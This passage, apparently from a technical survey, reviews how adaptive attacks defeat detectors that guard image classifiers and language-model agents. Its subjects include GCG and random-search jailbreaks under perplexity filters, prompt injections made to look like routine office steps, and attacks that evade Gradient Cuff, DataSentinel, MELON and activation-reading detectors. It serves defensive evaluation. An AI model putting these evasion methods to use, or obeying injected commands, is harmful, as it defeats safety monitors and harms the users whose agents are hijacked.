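The two losses were hard to balance because the dropout detector works with probabilities, which respond very unevenly to changes in the raw scores behind them. For a probability p from the sigmoid function, the slope is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a raw score of 0, about 0.018 at 4 and about 0.00005 at 10. A weight that balances the losses at one point in the search can therefore be thousands of times too small at another. Carlini and Wagner replaced the combined function with an average of ordinary losses, computed from raw scores, over many random versions of the network,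 and the attack's success rate rose to 98%.

The two-number example has the same weakness. If the original detector's score and threshold are both divided by 100, it flags the same inputs as before, but the weights that work now run from about 41 to 167. A tester who tries only weights of 0.1, 1 and 10 will find that the detector flags every input they produce that works on the model, and may report that it withstands adaptive attacks.

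If the attacker may go no farther than 2 from the start, the range narrows further, and with the original detector only weights between about 0.41 and 0.45 succeed. With λ = 1, the attacker uses the whole distance to reach (0, 2), where the detector's score is far below its threshold but the model doesn't comply. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, call this *perturbation waste*: the search keeps improving on one aim after meeting it, which leaves no distance for the other. They add that in a real network the right weight may change during the search, so in the worst case no fixed weight works throughout.

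Bryniarski and colleagues optimise one loss at a time instead of adding the classifier's and detector's losses together. If the classifier does not yet give the answer the attacker wants, the next step targets the classifier. Otherwise, it targets the detector. The two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, so each step undoes part of the last one. A refinement removes the part of each step that would affect the other loss. Using these methods, they evaded four published detectors that nobody had broken before. The developers of one had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time. The new attack succeeded 100% of the time within the same limit on distortion, with the detector set to reject 5% of ordinary images.

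That detector's developers plant a hidden weakness, a *honeypot*, in the classifier during training, so that attacks drift towards it and leave a recognisable pattern. They tested it with an attack that minimised a weighted sum, and the attack failed. In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) minimised the same weighted sum against an early version, and the detector did worse than guessing. He couldn't explain why the developers' attempt had failed, though the range of useful weights was narrow. A weight of 8 worked, but 5 was too small and 10 was too large. He completed the attack within two and a half hours of first opening the code. The developers then added randomness to the defence, and Bryniarski and colleagues later evaded a version with randomised neurons.

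In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-examined 13 defences from leading conferences and found that all were weaker than claimed, even though almost all of the developers had run their own adaptive attacks. One detector's developers had added four losses together and adjusted the weight of only one. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the loss for fooling the classifier would outweigh the other three. The developers had also reported that their attack succeeded 8.5% of the time with one standard classifier loss and over 32% with another, though this choice usually changes the rate by only a few percentage points. The size of the first loss's gradient could vary from 1 down to 0.00001 or less, and the developers' code did not correct for this.

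*Gradient masking* describes defences that make gradients uninformative without removing the errors. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) recount in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that several defences accepted at a major conference in 2018 depended on it, and that other researchers got around them shortly afterwards. Biggio and colleagues had met something similar years earlier with PDF detectors. Neural networks seemed much harder to evade than simpler detectors, but only because their scores were nearly flat for most malicious files, so the search had no slope to follow until the term for resemblance to legitimate files was added.

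A failed joint attack is therefore weak evidence for a detector until the tester has ruled out a poor search as the cause. One useful check is to run the same search against the classifier alone. *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that fewer than 7% of images from a joint attack fooled both a defended classifier and its detector. That low figure may partly reflect a weaker attack, since the images also fooled the undefended classifier less often than before. The paper suggests this was probably because the joint model gave a weaker gradient signal. Testing several weights also helps, and developers now do this more often. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025), for example, tests its new image detector over a range of weights.

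Sometimes a better search confirms that a detector has real strength. Tramèr and colleagues examined a system whose detectors were trained on inputs optimised to fool them. The developers' attack tried to raise the scores of many detectors when raising one would have been enough. Correcting this reduced the share of images that the system handled correctly under attack from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in the other. Doubling the number of steps and restarting the search ten times gained only one more percentage point, so it is reasonable to believe that most of the remaining 37% was real robustness, at least against small changes to an image.

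### What changes when the input is text

An attack on an image classifier has a definite goal, which is a wrong label. A language model can respond in countless ways, so the attacker needs a stand-in for success. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, use the opening of the reply they want. The model's loss is

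L_model(x) = −log P(desired opening | x)

where P is the probability that the model gives to that opening. The detector's loss rewards a high probability of the verdict "benign", or of the answer "No" if the detector is a language model that has been asked whether the text is an attack. Zhan and colleagues combine the two with weights α and 1 − α.

The stand-in is imperfect because a model can begin as the attacker hoped and then do something else. It also brings back the problem of scale, since the model's loss is summed over many tokens. If the desired opening has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.5, the model's loss is about 14, while the detector's loss on a one-word verdict with the same probability is about 0.7. Unless the attacker averages over tokens or adjusts the weight, the model's loss will dominate the combined loss.

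The detectors also differ in what they look for. The image detectors above look for signs of tampering, which may have little to do with why the classifier makes a mistake. Many text detectors look for a forbidden request or a planted command, which the attacker usually needs the protected model to find in the same text. This should reduce the overlap between the detector's blind spots and the inputs that work on the model, as in the example where the detector and the model both respond to 2a + b. The size of the reduction depends on how closely the detector's interpretation of a text matches the model's, and a small detector will often miss meanings that a large model picks up.

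The search is also harder because tokens are discrete. If the attacker adjusts a token's list of numbers using the gradient, the result almost never corresponds to a real token. Biggio and colleagues faced this problem with PDF files, in which a keyword can appear three or four times but not 3.2 times. They suggest choosing the possible change that best matches the direction of the gradient. In text, the attacker can likewise use the gradient to find promising substitutions, but then has to run both networks on them to see which actually lower the joint loss.

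Restricting the two-number example to whole numbers shows why the last step is necessary. This rules out the best point, (1.25, 1.5). Of the four whole-number points around it, (1, 1) doesn't work on the model, the detector flags (2, 1) and (2, 2), and only (1, 2) both works on the model and evades the detector. The gradient is the same at all four points, so the attacker can't use it to choose between them. With tens of thousands of possible tokens at every position, the search often stalls.

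The detector and the protected model may split text into tokens differently. One might treat "password" as a single token, while the other splits it into "pass" and "word". Their gradients then refer to different units, so the attacker can't simply add them. When the two models split text the same way, Zhan and colleagues optimise the weighted sum directly. When they don't, the attack alternates between a step against the protected model and a step against the detector.

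When an attacker alternates between the two networks, a step against one can undo the previous step against the other, as Carlini noticed with images. His correction removes the conflicting part of each step, but it needs both gradients to refer to the same numbers, so it doesn't carry over directly to text. Both models accept plain text, however, so an attacker can still compute the joint loss by scoring any candidate on both, and keep the candidate with the lowest total, whichever gradient suggested it.

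## Why optimising text is harder than optimising images

The third premise is that the joint search succeeds on text within the attacker's resources. The best evidence against this premise is from 2023, when Jain and colleagues tried such a search against one of the simplest text detectors. The search failed even though they had the weights of every model involved. They write that on images they would have expected an optimiser to satisfy both aims quickly.

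Part of the difficulty is that a gradient predicts the effect of small changes, while swapping one token for another replaces its whole list of numbers at once. The attacker can estimate the effect of a swap as

estimated change in loss = (new token's numbers − old token's numbers) · gradient

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The estimate is only reliable when the two lists are close together. Suppose that a token is a single number e and the loss is e². At e = 1 the gradient is 2. Moving to 0.9 should lower the loss by 0.2, and it does fall by 0.19. But if the only other token is at −3, the gradient predicts a fall of 8, and the loss actually rises by 8.

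Running the model on each candidate swap corrects such errors, but it takes a lot of computation. Jain and colleagues tested an attack called *greedy coordinate gradient* (GCG), which adds a suffix to a harmful request. According to Nasr and colleagues, GCG tries 512 candidates at each of 500 steps to find a suffix of only 20 tokens. Running this search on two models uses nearly all the computation that Jain and colleagues allowed the attacker. They estimate that such attacks need 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on image classifiers.

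### How a perplexity filter catches gibberish

Nothing in GCG's loss favours readable text, so its suffixes usually come out as gibberish. A perplexity filter takes advantage of this. For a text of n tokens, a language model's perplexity is

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. If every token has a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. The filter blocks any text above a threshold, and its developers don't need examples of attacks to build it.

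Gibberish can have a much higher perplexity than ordinary text. *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025) reports perplexities of about 6 to 320 for the requests in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests in plain English, and above 6,000 for most of the prompts that GCG produced.

Averaging over a whole prompt can hide a short stretch of gibberish. If 80 ordinary tokens have a perplexity of 20 and 20 gibberish tokens have a perplexity of 10,000, the perplexity of the whole prompt is only about 69. A *windowed* filter avoids this by scoring the prompt in short chunks and blocking the prompt if any chunk scores too high.

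Jain and colleagues tested both kinds of filter with five small open models. They set each threshold at the highest score of any unaltered AdvBench request, so that none of those requests would trigger the filter. The windowed filter caught every GCG-optimised prompt, and the plain filter missed at most about 1% with any model.

They then split GCG's objective between low perplexity and making the model comply. As they put more weight on perplexity, the attack's success rate soon fell below that of harmful requests with no suffix. At the largest usable weight, the suffixes were about as effective as no suffix, and while nearly all the prompts passed the plain filter, only about 20% passed the windowed one.

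The filter's weakness was that it blocked about one ordinary instruction in ten. The windowed version blocked between 2% and 16% of them, depending on which model computed the perplexity. Jain and colleagues suggest passing the blocked prompts to other defences instead of discarding them.

"Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models" found that attacks that must fool both a model and its filter were harder on text than on images, because existing text optimisers were weak and needed a lot of compute. It left open whether better optimisers would appear or whether filters work better for text than for images.

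### Searches that pass the filter

Better search methods later appeared. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) report the first attacks that are adapted to a perplexity filter and work against models with strong safety training. They think the low attack success rates that Jain and colleagues reported on models without such training created a false sense of security.

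Their own filter uses word statistics instead of a neural network. It estimates the probability of each token from how often that token follows the previous one in a trillion tokens of text. The filter blocks a prompt if any eight-token window scores above a threshold that 99.9% of natural text stays below. It reduced the success rate of the original GCG attack to practically zero.

Jain and colleagues added perplexity to the loss, so the search had to balance low perplexity against success in attacking the model. Boreiko and colleagues instead limited their searches to changes that pass the filter and chose among those by their effect on the model, so they didn't need to set a weight between the two goals.

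With this change, GCG succeeded on an average of 24% of requests across ten models, compared with 28% without a filter. The success rate of a *random search*, which tries random token changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients, fell only from 89% to 82%. Attacks designed from the start to produce fluent text averaged only 10% to 19%. The random search also puts the request in a human-written template, so its lead over GCG is not due to the search alone.

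These results support half of what Jain and colleagues concluded. Gradient-guided search remained weak even after Boreiko and colleagues adapted it well, but a search that ignores gradients could satisfy both aims most of the time.

The random search also needed only modest computation. On Llama 2 7B, a small safety-trained model from Meta, it succeeded on 90% of 50 requests with no filter, and on 62% with either the word-count filter or a windowed filter that used Llama 2's own perplexity. The second filter raised the median computation almost sevenfold, to 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, which would take about 40 minutes on a graphics processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second. Boreiko and colleagues argue that such a filter looks robust mainly because it makes testing computationally demanding. Jain and colleagues would count the extra computation as a benefit, but 40 minutes is unlikely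 to stop a determined attacker.

The filter did have some effect. When Boreiko and colleagues tightened it until it blocked 5% of natural text, the random search struggled to exceed a 25% success rate on Llama 2 7B. Few operators could accept that many false alarms, and they can be far more common in other languages. Even at the lenient threshold, the filter rejected 29% of test requests in German and 69% in Finnish, compared with 0.3% in English.

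Other searches avoid gibberish. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) compares four earlier attacks under a perplexity filter. The one whose loss includes a fluency term succeeded 26% of the time, and the other three never succeeded. The attack in *LatentBreak* (2025) substitutes words while preserving the meaning of the request. Its success rate remained substantial under a windowed perplexity filter, while the rates of several other attacks fell to almost zero.

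AutoDAN was one of the attacks that the filter in *LatentBreak* stopped, although *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* had measured ordinary perplexities, from 12 to 270, for AutoDAN's prompts. The difference may come from how the text was scored, since that paper measured whole prompts and *LatentBreak* scored only the window with the highest perplexity. A defender can catch more attacks by scoring the right part of the text. *Logit-Gap Steering* (2025), which produced low-perplexity suffixes with little compute, likewise suggests that scoring the suffix alone would catch some attacks that whole-prompt scoring misses.

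A perplexity filter may not stop attacks written in ordinary language at any threshold. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested one at five thresholds on 3,000 records of fluent jailbreak attempts, and the perplexity score never triggered it. The protected models complied in 346 of the records. The paper describes this as a failure of deployment, because the filter does work against the gibberish it was meant for.

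All these searches could easily optimise perplexity, because it has little to do with whether a text makes a model comply. *Logit-Gap Steering* also tested a detector that judges how harmful the model's answer is. The detector blocked 52% to 56% of attacks whichever method had produced the suffix, so fluent suffixes gave the attacker no advantage against it.

### When a failed search means little

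Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied how a defence can make a search miss inputs that exist. They use *obfuscated gradients* for gradient masking that results from a defence's design, and describe three forms:

- *Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong, for example because the defence includes a step that has no slope.
- *Stochastic gradients* vary from one run to the next because the defence makes random choices.
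- *Vanishing or exploding gradients* become too small or too large to use after passing through a very deep computation.

Attackers can work around each of these. They can compute the defence's real output but calculate the gradient using a smooth approximation of the step that blocks it. They can also average the gradient over many random choices, or restate the problem in variables that have usable gradients. Athalye and colleagues used these workarounds against the 2018 conference defences mentioned earlier. Seven of the nine defences they examined depended on obfuscated gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partially.

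They also list signs that a search is failing for this reason: attacks that repeat many small steps do no better than attacks that take one step, white-box attacks do no better than black-box ones, or random guessing finds errors that gradients miss. It is also a sign if allowing larger changes doesn't make an attack more successful, or if the attack still sometimes fails however large the changes are. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that these signs don't cover every case, so a defence that shows none of them may still have obfuscated gradients.

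A perplexity filter's score has a good gradient, so the filter doesn't obfuscate gradients, but text attacks can't follow gradients well, whatever the detector. The symptoms can look the same as those of obfuscated gradients, and the results of Jain and colleagues include two of them. At higher weights on perplexity, the search produced suffixes that did worse than no suffix, even though using no suffix would have passed the filter. When they tried shorter suffixes at the largest usable weight, those of 10 tokens succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 32% for those of 20. A good search should rarely do worse when it can use twice as many tokens.

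An attacker who can change an image without limit can always make the classifier label it as they wish, so a success rate that stays low when large changes are allowed can be a sign that the attack is weak. This sign is less reliable for a joint attack on a detector and the model it protects. An attacker who can write any text can always get past the detector, but perhaps never with a text that also works on the model. A low success rate can then mean that the detector and the model respond to the same thing.

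### Gradient Cuff

Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*, present a detector that tests how firmly a model refuses a prompt. If p(x) is the probability that the model refuses the prompt x, they define its *refusal loss* as

φ(x) = 1 − p(x)

The detector estimates this by generating ten replies and counting those that contain a stock refusal such as "I cannot". If more than half do, it blocks the prompt. Otherwise it shifts the numbers that represent the prompt in ten random directions, generates ten more replies for each, and estimates how steeply φ changes. Hu and colleagues found that φ tends to change more steeply around malicious prompts, so the detector blocks a prompt if the slope exceeds a threshold. Checking one prompt can take 10 × (10 + 1) = 110 replies.

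The attacker cannot compute the exact gradient of φ, because the detector checks for set phrases in replies that the model generates at random. In Athalye and colleagues' terms, φ's gradients are both shattered and stochastic. Hu and colleagues adapted GCG to get around this by searching for a suffix that works on both the prompt and randomly shifted copies of it, which should make φ flatter.

The search barely helped the attacker. On Vicuna, an open model with weak safety training, the share of attacks that the detector or the model refused fell from 89.2% to 88.0%. On Llama 2 it fell from 98.8% to 98.6%. Hu and colleagues also found that the median slope on Vicuna fell from 876 to 636, still far above the detector's threshold of 131. They explain that a suffix is much harder to find when it has to work on many copies at once, so the test can't show whether low-slope prompts that beat the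 model exist.

PAIR did better than GCG with less access. It uses a second language model to rewrite the request based on the protected model's replies, so it doesn't need any weights. When Hu and colleagues adapted PAIR to their detector, the refusal rate on Vicuna dropped from 69.4% to 35.6%. A black-box attack beating a white-box one is among the warning signs on the list, but it isn't conclusive here because PAIR can rewrite the whole request, while GCG only adds a suffix.

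The adapted PAIR had no such effect on Llama 2, where refusals went from 77.0% to 77.8%. TAP, another attack that rewrites requests, lowered them from 95.0% to 89.8%. Gradient Cuff may therefore be somewhat effective when the protected model refuses readily. It works by measuring the model's own refusals, so it has less to measure in a model like Vicuna, which refuses less readily.

### A detector with a large margin

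In *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, Thapliyal (2026) tested a detector against gradient-based and token-swap attacks, with almost opposite results. The detector is a *state-space model*, a network that reads tokens one at a time and updates a running summary. It has only about 54,000 parameters and flags any prompt that scores above 0. It caught 517 of the 520 AdvBench requests without having been trained on them.

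The gradient test used 20 prompts. The attack could shift the numbers representing each prompt by a total distance of up to 0.5, and the result didn't have to correspond to real tokens. After 100 steps, the average score had fallen from 3.681 to 3.675, and the detector still flagged all 20 prompts. If the score kept falling in proportion to the shift, the attack would need a shift about 600 times larger to reach the threshold. Thapliyal also attributes the failure to the scores being much too far above the threshold for the permitted change.

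Attacks that swapped whole tokens had no such limit on distance. In tests on 30 plainly worded harmful requests, with at most ten swaps each, a black-box attack that saw only the detector's scores got 93% past it. A white-box attack that used gradients to choose the swaps got all 30 past. So gradients were useful on text here, once the attack could make changes of a realistic size. Limiting the attack to small shifts had made the detector look far stronger than it was.

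Thapliyal counted an attack as successful when it passed the detector, which is half of the joint objective. A swap that removes a request's harmful meaning would also lower the detector's score. Neither attack got any requests wrapped in role-play or a stock jailbreak template past the detector. Thapliyal thinks this is because a template spreads the signs of harm over many tokens. Ten swaps also change a smaller part of a longer prompt, so a longer search might have succeeded.

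The paper's main result, a mathematical guarantee, has similar limits. It covers a much smaller classifier of toxic comments, not the jailbreak detector. Thapliyal proves conditions under which no shift below a given size can change the classifier's verdict. The best version had this guarantee for 59% of test examples, but the size was smaller than the shift a typical typing error causes.

### Searching without gradients

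Nasr and colleagues distrust gradient attacks on language models because small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects, and they recommend searching over text directly. One of their methods rewards a language model for progress so that it learns to propose better attacks. Another keeps a pool of attacks and has a language model suggest variations on the best ones. They also recruited human attackers, who often do better than the algorithms.

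This reverses the experience with images, where simple gradient methods broke defences far more reliably than any person could. It also weakens the objection to the third premise. Jain and colleagues showed that one kind of search does badly on text, but an attacker can use another, and the methods that Nasr and colleagues recommend succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences they were tested on. Nasr and colleagues also argue that a defence isn't secure just because breaking it takes a lot of computation, unless the amount approaches what is needed to break encryption. They consider a defence insecure if a cluster of graphics processors can overcome it in 24 hours.

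## How trained text detectors fared against attacks designed for them

The most direct tests of the third premise use detectors trained to recognise attacks and an attacker who knows which detector is in use. In the test by Zhan and colleagues, the attacker has the weights of both the detector and the protected model, as well as the wording of every prompt in the system.

### A gradient search with both sets of weights

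The protected model in these tests is an *agent*, a language model that can operate tools such as an email account. The attacker plants a command in the tool output that the agent reads. Zhan and colleagues took 100 such cases from InjecAgent, a public collection of simulated tasks. Half the commands ask for a single harmful action, such as a payment, and the other half require the agent to find private data and then send it to the attacker. They tested two agents, one using Vicuna 7B and the other using Llama 3 8B, a small Meta model trained to call tools. An attack succeeded if the agent took the harmful action, which is easier to judge than whether a chatbot's answer is harmful.

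The first detector was a small public classifier from the security company Protect AI, fine-tuned to recognise injections. It flagged 61% of the planted commands as originally written. After the joint search, it flagged 1% of those aimed at the Vicuna agent and 10% of those aimed at the Llama 3 agent. The search had to alternate between the detector and the agent because they split text into tokens differently, but this gave the detector little protection.

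The second detector was the agent's own language model, prompted separately to check whether the tool's output contained an injection. The prompt also included the user's request, so the model could check whether a command was related to it. Vicuna flagged 34% of the original injections and Llama 3 flagged 72%. Zhan and colleagues report that the adapted attacks brought detection rates close to zero in most cases.

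The texts that evaded detection also worked on the agents. The attacks succeeded more than half the time against each of the eight defences, which included a perplexity filter and several defences that weren't detectors. With no defence in place, the original commands had succeeded 56% of the time with Vicuna and only 9% with Llama 3. So for Llama 3, the search found text that got past the detector and also made the agent far more likely to follow the commands. Each search took about half an hour on one graphics processor, which almost any attacker could manage.

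Text optimised for a particular defence usually worked best against that defence. When the perplexity filter protected Vicuna, for example, attacks that were not adapted to the filter succeeded 24% of the time, while attacks that were adapted to it succeeded 76%.

Averaged over the defences, the attacks succeeded in about nine in ten cases that needed one harmful action. When the agent had to take two, they succeeded in 68% of cases with Vicuna and 57% with Llama 3, because the search had optimised only the agent's first step. Longer texts also made the search harder. Zhan and colleagues ran 16 cases from AgentDojo, a more realistic collection whose texts average about 3,800 tokens, compared with about 1,000 in InjecAgent. The search succeeded in 9 of the 16 cases with no defence and in 5 with the prompted detector. Sixteen cases are too few to establish the size of the gap, but the results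 fit the expectation that an attack that must work against two networks is harder to find than one that must work against one.

This study is the closest test of the full argument on text, because it combines a trained detector, a joint objective and white-box access. But it covers only two small models, and someone attacking a commercial application would rarely have the agent's weights. Zhan and colleagues also did not measure how many harmless texts the detectors flagged, or test several detectors together.

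### A search that sees scores but no weights

Nasr and colleagues attacked four detectors without using any model's weights. Three of them are small classifiers fine-tuned on harmless prompts and known attacks: Meta's Prompt Guard, PIGuard, and a detector from Protect AI. The fourth, Model Armor, is a proprietary Google service. They used the search that keeps a pool of candidates and has a language model rewrite the best ones. After each try, the attacker saw the agent's response and the detector's score and verdict.

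This search did not use gradient descent. Nasr and colleagues used gradients against only one of their 12 defences, which was an optimised prompt, not a detector. Their results are therefore evidence that detectors are weak against adaptive search in general, but do not show how much an attacker gains from having the weights. Someone attacking a live application often sees only whether the attack worked, but a private copy of the detector would give them the scores that this search used.

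The tests covered 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, with at most 800 queries for each. The table shows results for two protected models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. The "fixed attack" is a standard injection supplied with AgentDojo, and the last column includes only the scenarios in which the search succeeded.

| Protected model | Detector | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Median queries to first success |
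|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompt Guard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 72% | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Protect AI | 42% | 0% | 81% | 81 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Prompt Guard | 77% | 0% | 75% | 45 |
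| GPT-5 Mini | Model Armor | 61% | 0% | 56% | 76 |
| GPT-5 Mini | PIGuard | 54% | 0% | 49% | 82 |

The paper's headline result, success above 90% against three detectors and 71% against PIGuard, refers to Gemini 2.5 Pro. With GPT-5 Mini the rates are lower, but so is the rate with no detector at all. To see what a detector contributes, one has to compare it with the undefended row for the same model. Prompt Guard lowered the search's success by 6 percentage points with Gemini and not at all with GPT-5 Mini. PIGuard lowered it by 29 and 26 points. (Protect AI's figures are not strictly comparable, because Nasr and colleagues left out scenarios in which that detector mistook the attacker's target data for an attack and removed it.)

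Prompt Guard barely reduced the success of the fixed attack, from 30% to 26%. It seems to have missed most injections of this kind before anyone optimised against it, so the search had little to evade. PIGuard's result is more informative because PIGuard stopped the fixed attack completely, yet a search that adapted to it succeeded in 71% of scenarios with Gemini. A developer who tested PIGuard only on known attacks would miss this weakness.

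PIGuard resisted the attacks relatively well, but with it in place Gemini completed only 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%. Nasr and colleagues doubt whether the detectors that showed some resistance would keep it at a false-positive rate operators could accept.

The searches were short. With Gemini, the median successful attack took 21 to 46 queries with a detector and 13 without one. By the earlier calculation, an attacker guessing blindly would need thousands of queries to get past a detector that stops 99% of candidates. Most searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, and Nasr and colleagues expect that running several in parallel would raise the success rate against GPT-5 Mini too.

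### Injections that look harmless out of context

Many of the successful injections presented the attacker's action as a routine office step, such as logging a request or confirming a detail by email before the assistant answers the user. A real colleague or administrator might write the same text. Whether it is an attack depends on who wrote it and whether the user would want the step taken, and a detector that scores only the text has no information about either.

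This makes the weakness hard to train away. The agent follows the note because it looks like a legitimate instruction, and the detector passes it for the same reason. As in the earlier two-number example, the detector measures signs of hostility, while the agent responds to anything that sounds like part of its job. Training the detector on more hostile text would do little to make its measure match what the agent will follow.

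A detector that also sees the user's request has more information. Zhan and colleagues' prompted detector saw the request but still failed against a gradient search. Attackers may have less room to vary a jailbreak than an injection, because a request for weapon instructions has to convey in some form what it asks for. Nasr and colleagues tested these four detectors only on injections, so their figures don't measure performance against jailbreaks.

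### People as attackers

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants wrote injections for simulated agents and could watch each agent's reasoning and actions. Nobody told them whether a defence was in place, and they could not see detector scores. They still produced hundreds of successful attacks on the systems with detectors.

The contest and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common, covering detectors and other defences. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This compares one run of the search with the combined attempts of usually several hundred people. Three contestants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search beat the other two.

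The contest is much less useful for measuring how well a detector works. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without a detector and 23.8% succeeded with Prompt Guard. The success rate was higher with the detector for five of the six models tested. A filter is unlikely to help an attacker, so the difference probably comes from who took part and how practised they were. Nasr and colleagues warn that average success rates mix skilled attackers with beginners and people who submit the same thing repeatedly.

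### A detector trained against its own attacker

If detectors fail because their developers trained them on old attacks, an obvious remedy is to train them on attacks that adapt. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) tried this in *DataSentinel*, using *known-answer detection*. The detector is a language model instructed to repeat a random secret key and ignore the text that follows, which is the text under test. If the key is missing from the reply, something in the text has probably distracted the model, and the application treats the text as an injection. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the detector to be easier to distract than an ordinary model, so that an injected command would be more likely to make it omit the key.

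The training is a game between the detector and a simulated attacker. The attacker minimises the joint objective described earlier, except that L_detector(x) is now small when the detector repeats the key after reading x, and the weight, α, is on L_model(x). The developer then changes the detector's weights so that it loses the key on these attacks but still repeats it on clean texts. The two steps alternate for a fixed number of rounds. Together they approximate a *minimax* problem, in which the developer minimises the most that the attacker can achieve:

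min over detectors [ average of max over x ( −L_detector(x) − α · L_model(x) ) + β · average of L_detector(clean text) ]

The weight β controls how heavily training penalises false alarms. Without that last term, training could produce a detector that never repeats the key, which would catch every attack but also block every harmless text.

Liu and colleagues tested the resulting detector on seven language tasks, such as spotting spam and correcting grammar, using each as both the user's task and the attacker's. Across 35,700 texts from nine existing attacks, the detector missed almost none, and its false-positive rate was close to zero. It never missed more than 7% in any experiment with these attacks. They also tried three adaptive attacks, in which the attacker had white-box access to the detector and the protected model and lacked only the secret key. They report that the detector remained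 highly effective as long as the attacker's task was different from the user's.

Nasr and colleagues then attacked DataSentinel with their reinforcement learning method, which rewards a language model for progress. They used two of the original tasks, spotting spam and judging whether a text is positive or negative, and tried to make the protected model do one when the user had asked for the other. The model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defence, and the detector caught none of the attacks.

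This attack also used a weighted sum as its score. The score rewarded text that made both the attacker's desired answer and the secret key more probable, so the attack had the same joint objective but did not use gradients. The attacking model had also read the method section of Liu and colleagues' paper. Its first proposals all failed, with uniformly low scores. Midway through training, it found a few that partly worked and quickly refined them.

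### Why the first tests missed the weakness

Liu and colleagues restricted the simulated attacks to reduce the computation needed for training. Each attack consisted of a clean text, a connecting string, and an explicit instruction from the attacker, in that order. The search could change only the connecting string, and it used the same string for many pairs of tasks. The detector therefore trained on texts that openly contained a second command. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may weaken the simulated attacker, but say that the detector also caught attacks that could change the whole text.

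The detectors' results depend on how well the attacks searched for inputs that would evade them. According to Nasr and colleagues, the original tests used hand-designed adaptive attacks and GCG, which usually produces gibberish and so is unlikely to turn a blunt command into a fluent explanation.

The reinforcement-learning attack used text that redefined the user's task instead of telling the model to abandon it. The attacker's question became the main one, and the answer to the user's question became a clue to it. Liu and colleagues had already warned that their detector, DataSentinel, was less effective when the attacker's task was the same as the user's, since an attacker who only wants a wrong answer needs no new instruction. The redefinition seems to have extended that weakness to a different task. Nasr and colleagues tried only two short classification tasks, so their result shows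 that DataSentinel can fail badly, but not how often it would fail across all the combinations of tasks.

*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) argues that known-answer detection has a structural flaw that adaptive attacks can exploit even when developers fine-tune the detector. Nasr and colleagues' attack on another defence, MELON, suggests what such a flaw can look like. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent makes any of the same tool calls again, MELON flags an injection. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, a search by an attacker who knew nothing about MELON succeeded 76% of the time. Once the attacker knew how MELON worked, the search soon found injections that called for the harmful action only when the agent was working on the original request, and success rose to 95%.

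In principle, the same objection applies to known-answer detection. It tests a text in one situation, but the protected model reads the text in another, so a text that behaves differently in the two can pass the test. Keeping the key secret does not prevent this, because the attacker only needs to recognise the kind of test.

### Detectors that read the model's activations

Some detectors score the protected model's *activations*, the numbers its layers compute while it processes a prompt, instead of the text. To optimise against such a detector with gradients, an attacker needs the protected model's weights as well as the detector's, so a leaked detector of this kind is much less useful on its own than a leaked text classifier. White-box tests of these detectors therefore apply mainly to applications that use an open model.

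In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) re-tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals. They set each detector to flag about 5% of harmless prompts, then attacked it with a version of GCG that minimised a weighted sum of the model's loss and a loss designed for that detector. The next table shows the share of these adapted attacks that each detector caught. Its first column of figures comes from a separate test in the same paper, which used GCG jailbreaks, apparently without the adaptation.

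| Detector | GCG jailbreaks caught | Adapted attacks caught, Llama 2 7B | Adapted attacks caught, Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 4% | 0% |
| SaP | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| HSF | 38% | 28% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 71% | 12% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues estimate that, on average, 60% of the adapted attacks on Llama 2 and 88% of those on Vicuna both worked on the model and escaped detection. They also class JBShield, another detector that reads activations, as not resistant to adaptive attacks, but it is not among the four detectors they re-test.

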